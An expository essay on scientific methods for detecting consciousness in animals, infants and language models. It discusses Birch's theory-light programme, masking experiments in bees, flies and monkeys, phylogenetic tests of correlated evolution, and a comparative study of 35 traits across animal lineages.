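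The human evidence for this theory is weak. Merker relied on children born with severe damage to the cortex, who turn towards things, seem to recognise people and respond emotionally to their brothers and sisters. But these children cannot report experiences, and they have varying amounts of cortex left. Blindsight also counts against the theory, because people with the condition have an intact midbrain but report no visual experience in their blind field. Birch concludes that theory-heavy approaches face a dilemma. Human reports can strongly support a demanding condition for consciousness, but such a condition will reveal little about animals. An undemanding condition applies to many animals but has much weaker support.

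The philosopher Michael Tye proposes a "theory-neutral" approach. If pain causes a certain behaviour in humans, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have a reason to think the causes differ. The exception is necessary because the behaviour alone is not enough to show that something feels pain. Rats' spinal cords can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus even when disconnected from the brain, and so can a worm with 302 neurons.

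Tye therefore has to decide which differences matter. He denies that lacking a cortex is one of them, citing the same evidence from brain-damaged children that Merker used. Birch takes this as a sign that nobody can infer consciousness from behaviour without at least a rough theory of what consciousness requires.

### The steps of the programme

Birch assumes only the facilitation hypothesis, which is why he calls his approach "theory-light". The hypothesis rules out the view that conscious perception makes no difference to thinking, but he believes supporters of all the popular theories could accept it. For instance, someone who locates experience in the midbrain and someone who locates it in local loops in the visual cortex can both agree that experience helps with learning.

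The programme then has four main steps:

1. Find several abilities that conscious perception improves in humans, and check that they vary together.
2. Look for these abilities in another species.
3. Find a procedure, such as masking or distraction, that removes one of the abilities but spares a simpler one.
4. Check whether the same procedure removes the rest of the cluster and still spares simpler abilities.

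Steps 3 and 4 address the objection that bees may do everything on the list unconsciously. Ideally, a mask would stop bees from linking stimuli separated by a gap in time, adapting to a reversed rule and linking different senses, but not from learning about overlapping stimuli or links within one sense. Birch also hopes that researchers will compare many species to see whether the abilities evolved together.

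The first step is unfinished, and this affects the later ones. If delay conditioning depends on awareness, as several laboratories have found in humans, a mask that removed an animal's awareness might also remove delay conditioning, and the programme would wrongly treat this as evidence against the mask. A safer comparison would be the way an arrowhead automatically primes a response, since this survives masking in people.

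Visual illusions could provide another comparison. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines lie between a pair of converging lines, and the one nearer the point of convergence looks longer. Andrew Crump cites evidence that people are subject to this illusion only when they consciously see the display (in Birch, Broom and colleagues, *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?*, 2022). The Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger or smaller depending on the circles around it, persists even when people do not consciously see the display. An animal that lost the Ponzo illusion when the display was masked but kept the Ebbinghaus illusion would match the human pattern. The two illusion tasks are also more alike than learning across a gap and learning without one.

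Birch treats the abilities as symptoms of consciousness, so finding more of them strengthens the case for consciousness, but no number guarantees it. An animal that lacked most of them could still be conscious. In Birch and colleagues' collection, Heather Browning suggests that some animals might have only a few feelings, such as hunger or mild pressure. A programme based on what people can do with sights and sounds might miss such an animal.

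### Whether the mask and the cluster can support each other

Suppose a researcher flashes a mask after a coloured light, and bees stop learning that the light predicts sugar a few seconds later. She wants to know whether the mask has removed the bees' awareness of the light. Birch recommends testing whether the mask also removes the other abilities in the cluster. If it does, this supports the claims that the mask removes awareness and that the abilities depend on awareness.

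This looks circular. The researcher trusts the mask because it switches off the abilities linked to consciousness, and she links those abilities to consciousness in bees because the mask switches them off.

But she has some evidence for each claim before she tests any bees, because in people, similar masks remove awareness and the abilities seem to depend on it. The results could also go against her, because she chose the mask only for its effect on trace conditioning. It might leave the other two abilities intact or eliminate the simple ones as well.

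An invented example shows how much she could learn from four more results. She predicts that two more abilities will disappear and two simpler ones will survive. She considers three explanations of the mask's effect on trace conditioning, and starts with the probabilities in the second column. Each result has an 80% chance of matching her prediction under either of the first two explanations and a 50% chance under the third, independently of the other results.

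| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of all four results | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mask removes awareness, and all three abilities need awareness | 20% | 41% | 40.7% |
| The mask weakens the signal, and all three abilities need a strong signal | 20% | 41% | 40.7% |
| The mask affects trace conditioning for some unrelated reason | 60% | 6% | 18.6% |

The result doubles the probability that the mask removes awareness, so the argument is not circular. However, it raises the probability of the weakened-signal explanation just as much. More results like it would make the unrelated reason even less likely, but they would not help the researcher choose between the other two explanations.

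She could distinguish a weakened signal from a loss of awareness by changing how hard the colours are to tell apart. If the simple task used two very similar blues and the trace task used blue and yellow, a weakened signal should harm the simple task more. If the mask still removed trace learning but spared the simple task, a loss of awareness would be a better explanation.

Even then, the three abilities might share some unconscious requirement, such as holding information for a few seconds. Matthias Michel, another contributor to Birch and colleagues' collection, points out that nobody knows the limits of what unconscious minds can do. He therefore thinks research on animal consciousness should begin by identifying abilities that humans have because their mental states are conscious. These are difficult to identify. For example, a person reaching for a cup consciously sees it, but there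 is evidence that a separate, unconscious visual process guides her hand.

#### Checking the mask in another way

Crump proposes an independent check on the mask. Researchers would train an animal to touch one part of a screen when a stimulus is present and another when it is absent, then look for stimuli that the animal classifies as absent but still responds to correctly in another task. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported this pattern, which resembles human blindsight, in monkeys with damage to the visual cortex.

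*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* reports that monkeys with blindsight were less sensitive to a target when they had to indicate whether it was present than when they had to choose where it was. Caution alone would make a monkey answer "no" more often without changing its ability to detect the target, so the difference suggests that the two tasks use different information.

It is less clear that the monkey's "no" means it had no experience. The monkey chooses its response to get a reward. The same paper describes a human blindsight patient, G.Y., who tended to answer "no" when experimenters asked whether he was aware of a stimulus, but not when they asked him to guess whether one was there. People can answer either question, but researchers have no obvious way to tell a monkey which one they mean.

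Eye movements can sometimes replace the trained response. In *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*, experimenters showed a face to one eye and an object to the other, so that people saw them alternately. Each picture contained a small spot that jumped to a new position every two seconds, and people followed the spot in whichever picture they were seeing. The experimenters could infer which picture six volunteers were seeing from their eye movements, with an average accuracy of 93% when checked against the volunteers' button presses.

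The experimenters then used the method with two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. This avoids the problem of rewarding particular answers, but it assumes that a monkey's eyes follow its experience as a person's do. That assumption is plausible for monkeys, whose visual systems resemble ours, but would be much harder to defend for bees.

### Gottlieb's criticism

Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that the programme depends on theory more than it appears to. Even if all theorists accept that consciousness helps with some cluster of abilities, they may disagree about which abilities belong in it. To be theory-light, a marker must be something that supporters of different theories can accept as evidence, not merely something described without mentioning a theory.

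Gottlieb considers unlimited associative learning, a group of flexible learning abilities that includes trace conditioning and rapid reversal. Trace conditioning requires an animal to attend to a stimulus and keep it in working memory, which he takes to mean that the information must be globally accessed. He therefore thinks that whether trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness depends on whether global access is.

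For him, a fact E is evidence for a hypothesis H only if both of these are true, where k is a threshold such as ½:

P(H given E) > k

P(there is an explanatory connection between H and E, given H and E) > k

He adds the condition about explanation because a high probability is not enough for something to count as evidence. If a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills, he will almost certainly not become pregnant, but his taking the pills is not evidence that he won't.

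Gottlieb finds that global workspace theory clearly connects access with consciousness, as does Jesse Prinz's theory, which identifies conscious states with certain attended representations. One version of higher-order theory probably does too. He finds no suitable connection in recurrent processing theory, integrated information theory, the midbrain theory or most other higher-order theories. On a common higher-order theory, for example, a fruit fly that learned well across a gap would still need thoughts about itself and its own mental states to be conscious.

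His verdict on recurrent processing theory seems too strict. He argues that on this theory access and experience can each occur without the other, so neither explains the other. But smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. Similarly, if local loops in the visual cortex usually provide the information that reaches the workspace, access could be evidence of experience. One thing can also be evidence of another without explaining it, as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm.

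The criticism is more persuasive when applied to higher-order theories that say consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mind. Supporters of these theories could accept every result on the programme's list for bees and still deny that bees are conscious. Birch can reply that he chose the abilities based on experiments on people, regardless of what each theory implies. This gives supporters of different theories a shared starting point, but they can still disagree about an animal that has the abilities and lacks something one of their theories requires.

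Researchers also can't solve the problem by including a favourite marker from each theory. Bayne and colleagues warn that researchers would then have to decide how much weight to give each marker, and would probably base this on how credible they found the theory behind it.

Gottlieb also doubts the human evidence linking trace conditioning to awareness, because a 2012 experiment found a form of trace conditioning in people who were asleep. Unless the sleepers consciously perceived the stimuli, trace conditioning can occur without awareness of them. He accepts that trace conditioning might still justify precautions for insects, since precautions need less evidence than scientific conclusions.

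### What experiments on animals have found

#### Bees

Bees show something close to each of the three abilities in the facilitation hypothesis. In a 2011 experiment that Birch discusses, honeybees learned that an odour predicted sugar, which arrived about five seconds later. He calls this partial trace conditioning because nothing showed that the bees had learned how long the gap was, whereas people in the human eyeblink experiments have to time the blink to meet the puff of air. The odour might also have lingered until the sugar arrived, in which case there was no gap.

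Bumblebees can learn time intervals. In a 2006 experiment, they received one sugar reward and then another after 6, 12 or 36 seconds. They began extending their tongues about a third of the way through the interval, and did so more often as the second reward approached. This was not trace conditioning, because the first event was a reward rather than a neutral signal. The two experiments make it plausible that a bee could learn both the association and the interval, but neither showed a bee learning both.

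The evidence for rapid reversal is better. When experimenters swap the colours that indicate nectar and no nectar, bees learn the new rule in fewer than 100 trials, the length of a block in the masked-arrowhead experiment. Over repeated reversals, bumblebees seem to improve and honeybees to get worse. That difference may be evidence about intelligence, but it matters less to the programme, because masking prevented people from adapting quickly to even a single reversal.

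On links between the senses, Birch cites a 2018 experiment in which bumblebees learned that scent arranged in a cross or a circle came with a reward, and then preferred the same shape when they could only see it. In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (2020), Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres, either by touch in the dark or by sight without touch. Each group could then pick out the rewarded shape using only the other sense. Other researchers looked for similar transfer between temperature patterns and sight, and did not find it.

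The bees that recognised cubes and spheres must have stored something about shape that both sight and touch could use. The ability on the human list is different because it involves learning a new connection, such as one between a sound and a picture. A bee's brain might match felt shapes with seen ones without having to learn the match. None of these experiments used a mask, so they contribute to step 2 of the programme but not to steps 3 or 4.

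#### Fruit flies

Experiments with light avoid the problem of lingering odours. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence in Drosophila* reports that fruit flies learned to avoid a colour that disappeared before an electric shock began. When the shock came first, the flies formed the opposite kind of memory. They were therefore sensitive to the order of the events, though this does not show that they had learned the length of the gap.

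*Trace conditioning in insects* (Dylla, Galili and colleagues, 2013) explains that to learn to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time, an animal's brain has to retain some trace of the first. Insects have no hippocampus, so they must do this differently from people. The term "trace conditioning" describes what both learn, whatever the mechanism.

Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, studied both types of conditioning in flies moving through a virtual visual world. According to Gottlieb, the flies could learn across gaps of up to 20 seconds. Both types used cells in a ring-shaped part of the central complex, the region that Barron and Klein had compared with the midbrain. In trace conditioning, these cells stayed active through the gap, and distraction disturbed this activity. Distraction also reduced the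 accompanying activity of dopamine cells, but only in trace conditioning.

Birch counts distracting tasks among the procedures that might remove awareness, so this experiment provides much of what step 3 requires: an insect, an ability to test, a simpler one for comparison, and a procedure that affects the two differently. But distraction could interfere with the fly's memory of the first stimulus whether or not the fly was ever conscious of it. This explanation would be less likely if the same distraction also stopped flies from adapting to a reversed rule in a task that didn't require them to remember a stimulus across a gap in time.

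#### Monkeys

In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) used a task in which people respond in opposite ways to cues they can consciously see and cues just below the threshold of awareness. The review *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, which remains agnostic about whether animals are conscious, describes the version for monkeys. A circle appeared at random on the left or right of a screen, and a monkey earned a reward by looking at it. Just before the circle appeared, a square appeared on the opposite side, for 400 milliseconds on some trials and only 17 on others.

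With long cues, the monkeys looked at the target faster than with no cue, so they had learned that the square cue predicted a circle on the other side. With very brief cues, they were slower than with no cue, because their attention went to the square. Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys have both unconscious processing and a functional, human-like form of visual awareness.

Opposite effects are more informative than a single ability that fades. Brief cues slowed the monkeys down, whereas a cue that was only a weaker version of a long one should have helped them a little less. A sceptic can still explain the reversal by combining two unconscious processes. Suppose any flash delays a look towards the other side by 20 milliseconds, while following the learned rule saves 60 milliseconds but requires a longer cue. Long cues will then speed up the response by 40 milliseconds, and brief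 ones will slow it by 20. The human results make awareness a more plausible explanation, but the monkeys' responses alone fit both accounts.

Researchers could make the results harder for the sceptic to explain away by keeping the duration of the cue constant. If the cue helped the monkey when it was attending freely but hindered it when another target had just captured its attention, signal strength would be a less likely explanation for the difference. Researchers could then use the same cue in other tasks, such as having the monkey associate it with a sound or learn that it predicts something several seconds later.

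| Experiments | Ability | Procedure that might remove awareness | Steps of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | Partial trace conditioning, rapid reversal and transfer between senses, in separate experiments | None | Part of step 2 |
| Fruit flies | Trace conditioning | Distraction | Step 2 for one ability and much of step 3 |
| Monkeys | Learning that a cue predicts a target on the opposite side | A very brief cue | Steps 2 and 3 for one ability |

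None of these experiments included step 4, the only step that tests for a cluster. A mask or a distraction would have to affect several abilities in the same species, preferably in the same animals. Testing this seems feasible in bees, since experimenters have already trained them on versions of all three tasks.

### Whether a human cluster shows only human markers

If step 4 failed in bees, they might lack consciousness, or the cluster might include only the signs that consciousness has in humans. Bayne and Shea call this worry the anthropocentric objection. For example, a certain rhythm in the loops between thalamus and cortex might be an excellent marker of consciousness in mammals, but it would be useless for octopuses, whose nervous systems have a different structure.

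Their reply compares consciousness with nitrogen. Nitrogen is a gas in everyday conditions, and a chemist who knew it only in those conditions might think it had to be a gas. Once chemists understood what gives nitrogen its properties, they could see that it is a gas only because of ordinary temperatures and pressures, and can also be a liquid. Similarly, if researchers found that a particular way of processing information explains the human cluster, they could work out which markers depend on human brains. For example, mammals might need one type of neuron for that processing, while birds or octopuses do it with different cells.

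The comparison shows how understanding the mechanism could correct a human-centred list of markers. But chemists can cool nitrogen and check by other means that it is still nitrogen. Consciousness researchers would have to change the cells, keep the processing the same and check whether the subject was still conscious. They can do this only within narrow limits in people, and an octopus could give them no report to check. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell from the human cluster whether consciousness depends on the processing or on the cells that carry it out, as in Chin's example of the robot. Bayne and Shea accept that the strategy might yield a good test for mammals but leave researchers with little idea what to conclude about crabs.

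Birch tries to avoid this problem by looking for abilities, regardless of which parts of the brain produce them. This makes the test usable in species with very different brains, but it leaves out the information that the nitrogen reply depends on. In Birch and colleagues' collection, Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein argue that researchers must also study mechanisms to distinguish a true cluster from a "clutter" of features that happen to occur together. They recommend linking the abilities to the brain structures and computations that support them, even if the first proposals are provisional.

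Researchers could combine the two approaches. If distraction removed three abilities in flies, and the same cells in the central complex sustained all three, researchers could disturb those cells and see whether the abilities weakened in proportion. They would then know whether the abilities had a common cause in the fly, but they would still have to decide whether that cause was similar enough to the human one to count as consciousness.

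### Infants and neighbouring populations

Infants differ less from human adults than animals or machines do. Bayne and Shea argue that because infants are human, consciousness is very unlikely to have a different basis in them. Otherwise, one way of being conscious would have to appear in infancy and be replaced by another during development. So if researchers found the basis of consciousness in adults, they could look for it in infants.

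One mechanism can replace another during human development. A foetus gets oxygen through the placenta, and a few minutes after birth the child gets it through her lungs. So common ancestry and development do not guarantee that the same mechanism performs a function throughout life. But the source of oxygen has to change because of birth, and nobody has identified a comparable reason for consciousness to change its basis. The argument makes a separate infant form of consciousness unlikely, but it does not show when the adult form begins.

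Explaining why the markers of consciousness cluster also helps us interpret the absence of some markers in infants. In 2015 Goksan and colleagues scanned the brains of adults and newborns while lightly poking their feet. Of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults, 18 also responded in newborns. The other two were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which are both involved in emotion. Counting regions cannot show whether these two are essential to feeling pain. Bayne and Shea would answer this by finding out why the markers of conscious pain go together in adults and then checking whether the same cause is present in infants.

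Bayne and colleagues (2024) suggest extending tests population by population, starting with people whose consciousness nobody disputes and moving to similar groups before less similar ones. For infants, researchers might begin with children old enough to describe what they see, then test toddlers who can point, and only then babies. At each stage, they could check the new markers against any older ones still available.

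*A Neural Marker of Perceptual Consciousness in Infants* (Kouider et al., 2013) tested babies for a marker of conscious perception found in adults. In adults, a late brain response appears abruptly once a masked picture stays on the screen long enough for people to see it. The experimenters showed masked faces to 80 infants aged 5, 12 or 15 months. All three age groups had a late response that rose sharply once the face was shown for long enough, but it began about 900 milliseconds after the face appeared in the youngest group and about 750 milliseconds in the older ones, compared with roughly 300 in adults.

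The similar pattern suggests that infants have an early version of the adult process, and their immature brains could account for the delay. But a sharp rise in one brain response could also come from a process that is unconscious in babies. A test for the cluster would use the same masked faces in a learning task, where a face predicts a sound several seconds later. Two different markers would agree if babies learned this link only when the face was on the screen long enough to produce the late response, while simpler effects of the face continued at shorter durations.

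Uncertainty accumulates even when researchers extend the tests gradually from one population to the next. If each of four extensions had a 90% chance of being sound, and they were independent, the chance that all four were sound would be about 66%. The method helps most when each group provides some evidence of its own, such as a toddler's pointing. Mammals and insects may not be linked by a series of neighbouring groups with overlapping tests.

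### Language models

Language models learn largely by predicting text, much of it people's accounts of what they saw, felt and remembered. A model can describe a feeling, express doubt about it and refer back to it later because these things go together in human writing. A system that has learned from human behaviour can thus meet behavioural criteria for consciousness whether or not it is conscious, which Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). The signs may still cluster, but the training text is a common cause that already explains why. If background theory includes the model's having learned from people, there may be no excess clustering left for consciousness to explain. This problem does not arise for bees, which have never learned from descriptions of human experience.

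Evidence about a model's internal workings is therefore more useful than what it writes. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, inserted patterns of activity that represented particular concepts into the company's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the inserted concept about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that a few of its reports depended on its internal state, though a report can depend on internal state without any experience. Bayne and Shea think that if a certain kind of information processing unified the human cluster, researchers could check fairly easily whether a computer had it. If the unifying property belonged only to living things, the natural kind strategy alone could not settle whether a machine might be conscious in some other way.

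## Whether traits that evolved together share one underlying property

In masking experiments, researchers look for abilities that disappear together within a fraction of a second. Birch proposes looking for a similar pattern over millions of years. The pattern would appear if lineages that evolved trace conditioning nearly always evolved rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning soon afterwards, while lineages without trace conditioning rarely evolved either. Birch thinks that if the same abilities clustered both under masking and over evolutionary time, they would support a much more secure inference to consciousness than any single marker could.

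He thinks the case would be strongest if the abilities varied together on every timescale: within an experiment, as an individual develops and ages, among members of a species, and across species. In 2020 he wrote that nobody yet had evidence about how far the abilities correlate across animal groups, though he thought researchers could collect it in the long term. Even with that evidence, researchers would have to account for related species resembling one another because they share ancestors.

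### Why counting species misleads

Suppose researchers test 20 species and find that ten have both trace conditioning and rapid reversal learning, while the other ten have neither. If the two abilities were unrelated, any ten of the 20 species would be equally likely to be the ones with rapid reversal learning. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten species from 20, and only one matches the ten with trace conditioning, so the one-sided exact probability of this result is 1 in 184,756.

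This calculation treats the species as 20 separate pieces of evidence. But the ten species with both abilities may all descend from one ancestor that the other ten do not share. Each ability may then have arisen only once, in that ancestor, and the ten species may have inherited both.

An evolutionary tree of 20 species has 38 branches if every split produces two. If each ability arose once and was equally likely to arise on any branch, the chance that both arose on the same branch is 1 in 38. Counting species instead of origins therefore makes the coincidence look almost 5,000 times less likely than it is. Long branches make coincidences more likely, because they leave more time for both abilities to arise. If trace conditioning arose on a branch that made up a fifth of the tree's total length, the chance that reversal learning arose there too would be about 1 in 5.

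Several independent origins would be much better evidence than a single origin. If two abilities had each arisen on three branches of the evolutionary tree, and every set of three branches were equally likely, the chance that both had arisen on the same three would be 1 in 8,436.

#### Comparing relatives

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed how to correct for shared ancestry for traits measured on a scale. His method, called independent contrasts, uses differences between related species. Two sister species started from the same ancestor, so any difference between them has built up since they split, independently of changes elsewhere in the evolutionary tree.

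Felsenstein assumed that traits change like a random walk, which tends to produce larger differences over longer periods. His method therefore divides each difference by the square root of the evolutionary time that separates the two relatives. It then estimates the traits of each pair's ancestor and compares the ancestors in the same way, until it reaches the base of the tree. A tree of 20 species gives 19 comparisons.

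Suppose four species, W, X, Y and Z, score 10, 12, 20 and 22 on a test of trace conditioning and 30, 32, 42 and 40 on a test of reversal learning. W and X are sister species, and so are Y and Z.

| Relatives compared | Difference in trace score | Difference in reversal score | Time separating them | Differences corrected for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 2 | 2 | 2 million years | 1.4 and 1.4 |
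| Y and Z | 2 | −2 | 2 million years | 1.4 and −1.4 |
| The ancestors of the two pairs | 10 | 10 | 49 million years | 1.4 and 1.4 |

Each time is the total for both lines of descent, and the last one includes an extra million years because the ancestors' scores are only estimates. Across the four species, the two scores correlate at 0.96, mostly because of one ancient split. Across the three corrected comparisons, the correlation is 0.34, which means very little in such a small sample.

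#### Traits that are present or absent

Researchers often record only whether a species has an ability. In 1994, Mark Pagel introduced a test of correlated evolution for traits recorded as present or absent. It compares two models of how lineages gain and lose a pair of traits. In the independent model, each trait has one rate of gain and one rate of loss, so there are four rates in all. In the dependent model, each of these rates can differ depending on whether the other trait is present, so there are eight.

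The test finds the rates that make the observed species most probable under each model, and then calculates:

2 × ln(probability under the dependent model ÷ probability under the independent model)

If the result is above about 9.5, the dependent model fits significantly better at the usual 5% threshold. The test suits Birch's question because researchers can use the dependent model to check whether lineages with trace conditioning gain reversal learning faster than lineages without it.

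In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn argued that a single coincidence can still look like a pattern in Pagel's test and others of its type. In the 20-species example, suppose all the branches are equally long and the common ancestor had neither ability. The independent model then requires two rare events on the same branch, while the dependent model requires only one, because gaining one ability can lead almost immediately to gaining the other. The species' observed abilities are about 53 times as probable under the dependent model, which gives a test statistic of 7.9, just short of significance.

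If each side of the tree had 50 species instead of ten, the ratio would rise to about 270 and the test would give 11.2. The researchers would report correlated evolution, even though each ability had still arisen only once. The extra species make both events look rarer, because they add many branches on which neither ability arose.

Maddison and FitzJohn describe another misleading case, in which one trait arises once and a second then arises many times, but only among descendants of the species in which the first arose. For instance, trace conditioning might have arisen in the ancestor of a group of insects, and reversal learning several times within that group. Anything else that the ancestor passed on, such as the habit of returning to a nest, could be responsible for the repeated origins of reversal learning, even though they look like strong evidence that the two traits are linked.

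Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing pairs of close relatives from separate parts of the tree, where one member of each pair has trace conditioning and the other does not. With ten pairs, the probability that the species with trace conditioning would be the better reversal learner in every pair by chance is 1 in 1,024. That is far less extreme than 1 in 184,756, but here each pair is a separate piece of evidence.

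### Other reasons traits evolve together

Repeated joint origins would rule out coincidence, but they would not show that one property produces the traits, because natural selection can favour two traits for the same reason. Sharks and dolphins both have fins and streamlined bodies because both traits help an animal swim fast, and no single property inside the animals has to produce both. Similarly, an insect that forages in a changeable environment might benefit both from linking events separated in time and from quickly abandoning a rule that no longer works.

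One trait can also make another useful. An animal with sharp vision sees a blurred image when it turns quickly, unless its eyes move to compensate. Animals with blurry vision gain much less from such eye movements. Mobile eyes should therefore tend to evolve in animals with sharp vision, even if the two traits depend on different genes and different parts of the body.

Shared genes or development could have the same result. The genes that control how an eye develops also affect nearby parts of the head and the brain regions that receive the eye's signals. A mutation in one of these genes could change several traits at once.

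Larger brains might also explain why these traits occur together, since more neurons might improve memory, attention and learning even if they share no single process. Absolute size cannot be the whole explanation, because bees have about a million neurons and still show versions of all three abilities in the facilitation hypothesis. But differences in size might explain why some related species do better than others on several tests.

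| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The same selection pressure | Breeding animals for one trait leaves the other unchanged |
| One trait makes another useful | The traits usually evolve in the same order |
| Shared genes or development | Mutations that alter one trait often alter the other |
| Larger brains | Among species with similar numbers of neurons, the correlation disappears |
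| One property at work in each animal | Disrupting that property removes both traits at once |

Insects can be selectively bred for better learning. In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that fruit flies evolved better learning within 15 generations when they bred from flies that had learned to avoid an unpleasant food. Researchers could breed flies for learning to link stimuli separated by a gap in time, in conditions where reversal learning brought no benefit, and then test their descendants on reversal. If the descendants were better at both, the explanation could be shared genes, bigger brains or one underlying property, but not a shared selection pressure.

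If consciousness requires many neurons, controlling for brain size could also remove correlations between traits that are due to consciousness. It would be better to combine the evolutionary evidence with a test on individual animals, such as whether masking a light stops a bee from both trace and reversal learning. A shared process in the bee's brain would give us reason to expect that result, while a shared selection pressure in the distant past would not.

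The abilities might also fail to evolve together even if consciousness helps with all of them. An animal could be conscious of a light but lack the memory needed to link it with something that happens five seconds later. A weak correlation across species would therefore be evidence against the cluster, but it would not show that the abilities have nothing in common.

### Unlimited associative learning

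The best-known proposal for a package of learning abilities that marks the evolution of consciousness comes from Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they distinguish limited associative learning, such as simple conditioning, from what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of the unlimited kind can:

- learn about a combination of features, such as an object that is red and green and tastes sour
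- learn about a new stimulus that triggers no reflex and has no earlier association with anything good or bad
- use something it has already learned about to learn about something else, which psychologists call second-order conditioning
- link events separated by a gap in time
- change the value it gives to a stimulus when circumstances change.

Together, these abilities let an animal learn about a very wide range of objects and actions. Ginsburg and Jablonka treat them as an "evolutionary transition marker", a sign that a lineage has become conscious.

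They set out the argument with Birch in a 2020 primer. They list eight hallmarks of consciousness:

1. making information globally accessible
2. binding features into a unified whole
3. attending selectively
4. representing things in the world
5. integrating information over time
6. evaluating things as good or bad
7. acting as an embodied agent
8. distinguishing oneself from everything else.

They think theorists implicitly agree that any creature with all eight is conscious, while disagreeing about which of the eight are necessary. They also argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. If the theorists are right and this kind of learning does require all eight, an animal capable of it is conscious.

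The shared requirements are also supposed to explain why the abilities form a package. According to the primer, which Gottlieb quotes, the abilities are correlated because they depend on "overlapping underlying mechanisms". As in Thomson's model, overlapping mechanisms could produce a package without a single underlying property. To infer consciousness from the package, the primer relies on the claim that the eight hallmarks are together sufficient for it.

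There is some evidence for one of the requirements. Gottlieb describes an eyeblink experiment from 2000 in which volunteers who had to predict the air puff showed trace conditioning. Those who had to predict their own blinks did not, presumably because the task drew their attention away from the link between the tone and the puff. Experiments on insects also link trace conditioning with attention. But these results concern only one ability and one hallmark. To show that the package depends on shared mechanisms, researchers would need to show that distraction also disrupts second-order conditioning, learning about combinations, and changes of value, and then show the same for the other hallmarks.

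Halina, Harrison and Klein warned in 2022 that a supposed cluster may be only a "clutter", and their warning applies to the eight hallmarks. Richard Brown, Joseph LeDoux and David Rosenthal have pointed out that the list is varied. It is not obvious that evolution would have assembled these traits as a unit. Learning about a red and green object might mainly require binding features, while learning across a gap in time might mainly require memory. A lineage could then evolve either ability without the other, and listing both under one name would not be a reason to infer one from the other.

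Gottlieb's own criticism of the programme depends on whether the abilities form a natural cluster. He concentrates on trace conditioning and extends his conclusions to the other abilities because the primer describes them as such a cluster. If they are a clutter, his conclusions about trace conditioning may not apply to the rest, and finding trace conditioning in fruit flies is only weak evidence that flies have the other abilities.

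To find out whether these abilities occur together, researchers would have to score each one separately in many species and look for species that have some but not others. If they recorded only whether an animal had unlimited associative learning, they would be assuming what they wanted to test.

### A comparison of 35 traits

In the widest recent comparison of this kind, *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2024) recorded the presence or absence of 35 traits in 17 lineages covering most of the animal kingdom. They wanted to learn why three distantly related lineages seem to have evolved complex brains and cognition: vertebrates, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and euarthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives). The other 14 lineages ranged from sponges to segmented worms.

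The traits covered bodies, senses, brains, movement, behaviour and learning. Coombs and Trestman searched the scientific literature for every combination of trait and lineage, 595 in total. They found nine "advanced" traits that all three complex lineages have and at most one other lineage shares. They call six of these pivotal:

- flexible limbs
- high-resolution eyes
- layered brain structures that process vision
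- mobile eyes
- a sense of rotation in three dimensions
- fast movement, of at least a metre per second.

The other three are building things, returning to a central place after foraging, and unlimited associative learning. Coombs and Trestman suggest that the pivotal traits let animals move quickly through three-dimensional space while controlling what they saw, and that this provided a basis for complex cognition.

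No other lineage has all nine advanced traits, but some have one or more of them. Segmented worms have four, including high-resolution eyes. Some jellyfish move fast, and brittle stars have flexible limbs. The only traits found solely in the three complex lineages are the sense of rotation, foraging from a central place and unlimited associative learning, though Coombs and Trestman know of no research on whether segmented worms are capable of the last of these.

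#### How the method shapes the result

Coombs and Trestman assumed from the start that complex cognition had evolved only in these three lineages, and they removed any trait that one of the three lacked. For example, they left out colour vision because they found no evidence of it in molluscs, the larger group to which cephalopods belong. This rule exaggerates the contrast between the three lineages and the others. Suppose a researcher begins with many unrelated traits, each present in a quarter of all lineages, and keeps only those that occur in all three chosen lineages. Those three will have all of the remaining traits, and the other lineages will have about 25% of them.

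The rule does not explain everything, because it guarantees that the three lineages have the traits but not that the others lack them. Coombs and Trestman also cite the segmented worms as a surprising result that their method did not guarantee.

Coombs and Trestman credited a lineage with a trait if even one of its species had it, so two traits could count as occurring together even if no animal had both. Lineages with many species also had more chances to qualify. If one species in 1,000 had a trait, a lineage of 200 species would have about an 18% chance of including such a species, and a lineage of 20,000 would almost certainly include one. In their reply to commentators, *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (2025), they report that lineages with more species do tend to have more of the traits. They suggest that pivotal traits help lineages to diversify,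 but their scoring rule could produce some of the same correlation. The rule can't produce all of it, since roundworms and flatworms each have about 20,000 species and no pivotal traits.

#### The trait-linkage hypothesis

Coombs and Trestman also propose that certain traits are linked, so that bodies, eyes and brains tend to become more complex together. To examine this trait-linkage hypothesis, they divided the 17 lineages into 65 classes, with clams and octopuses, for example, in separate classes of molluscs. They then rated the complexity of each class's body, vision and brain from 0 to 4.

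| Ratings for body, vision and brain | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| All three the same | 38 |
| Two the same and the third one level away | 21 |
| Two the same and the third further away | 4 |
| All three different | 2 |

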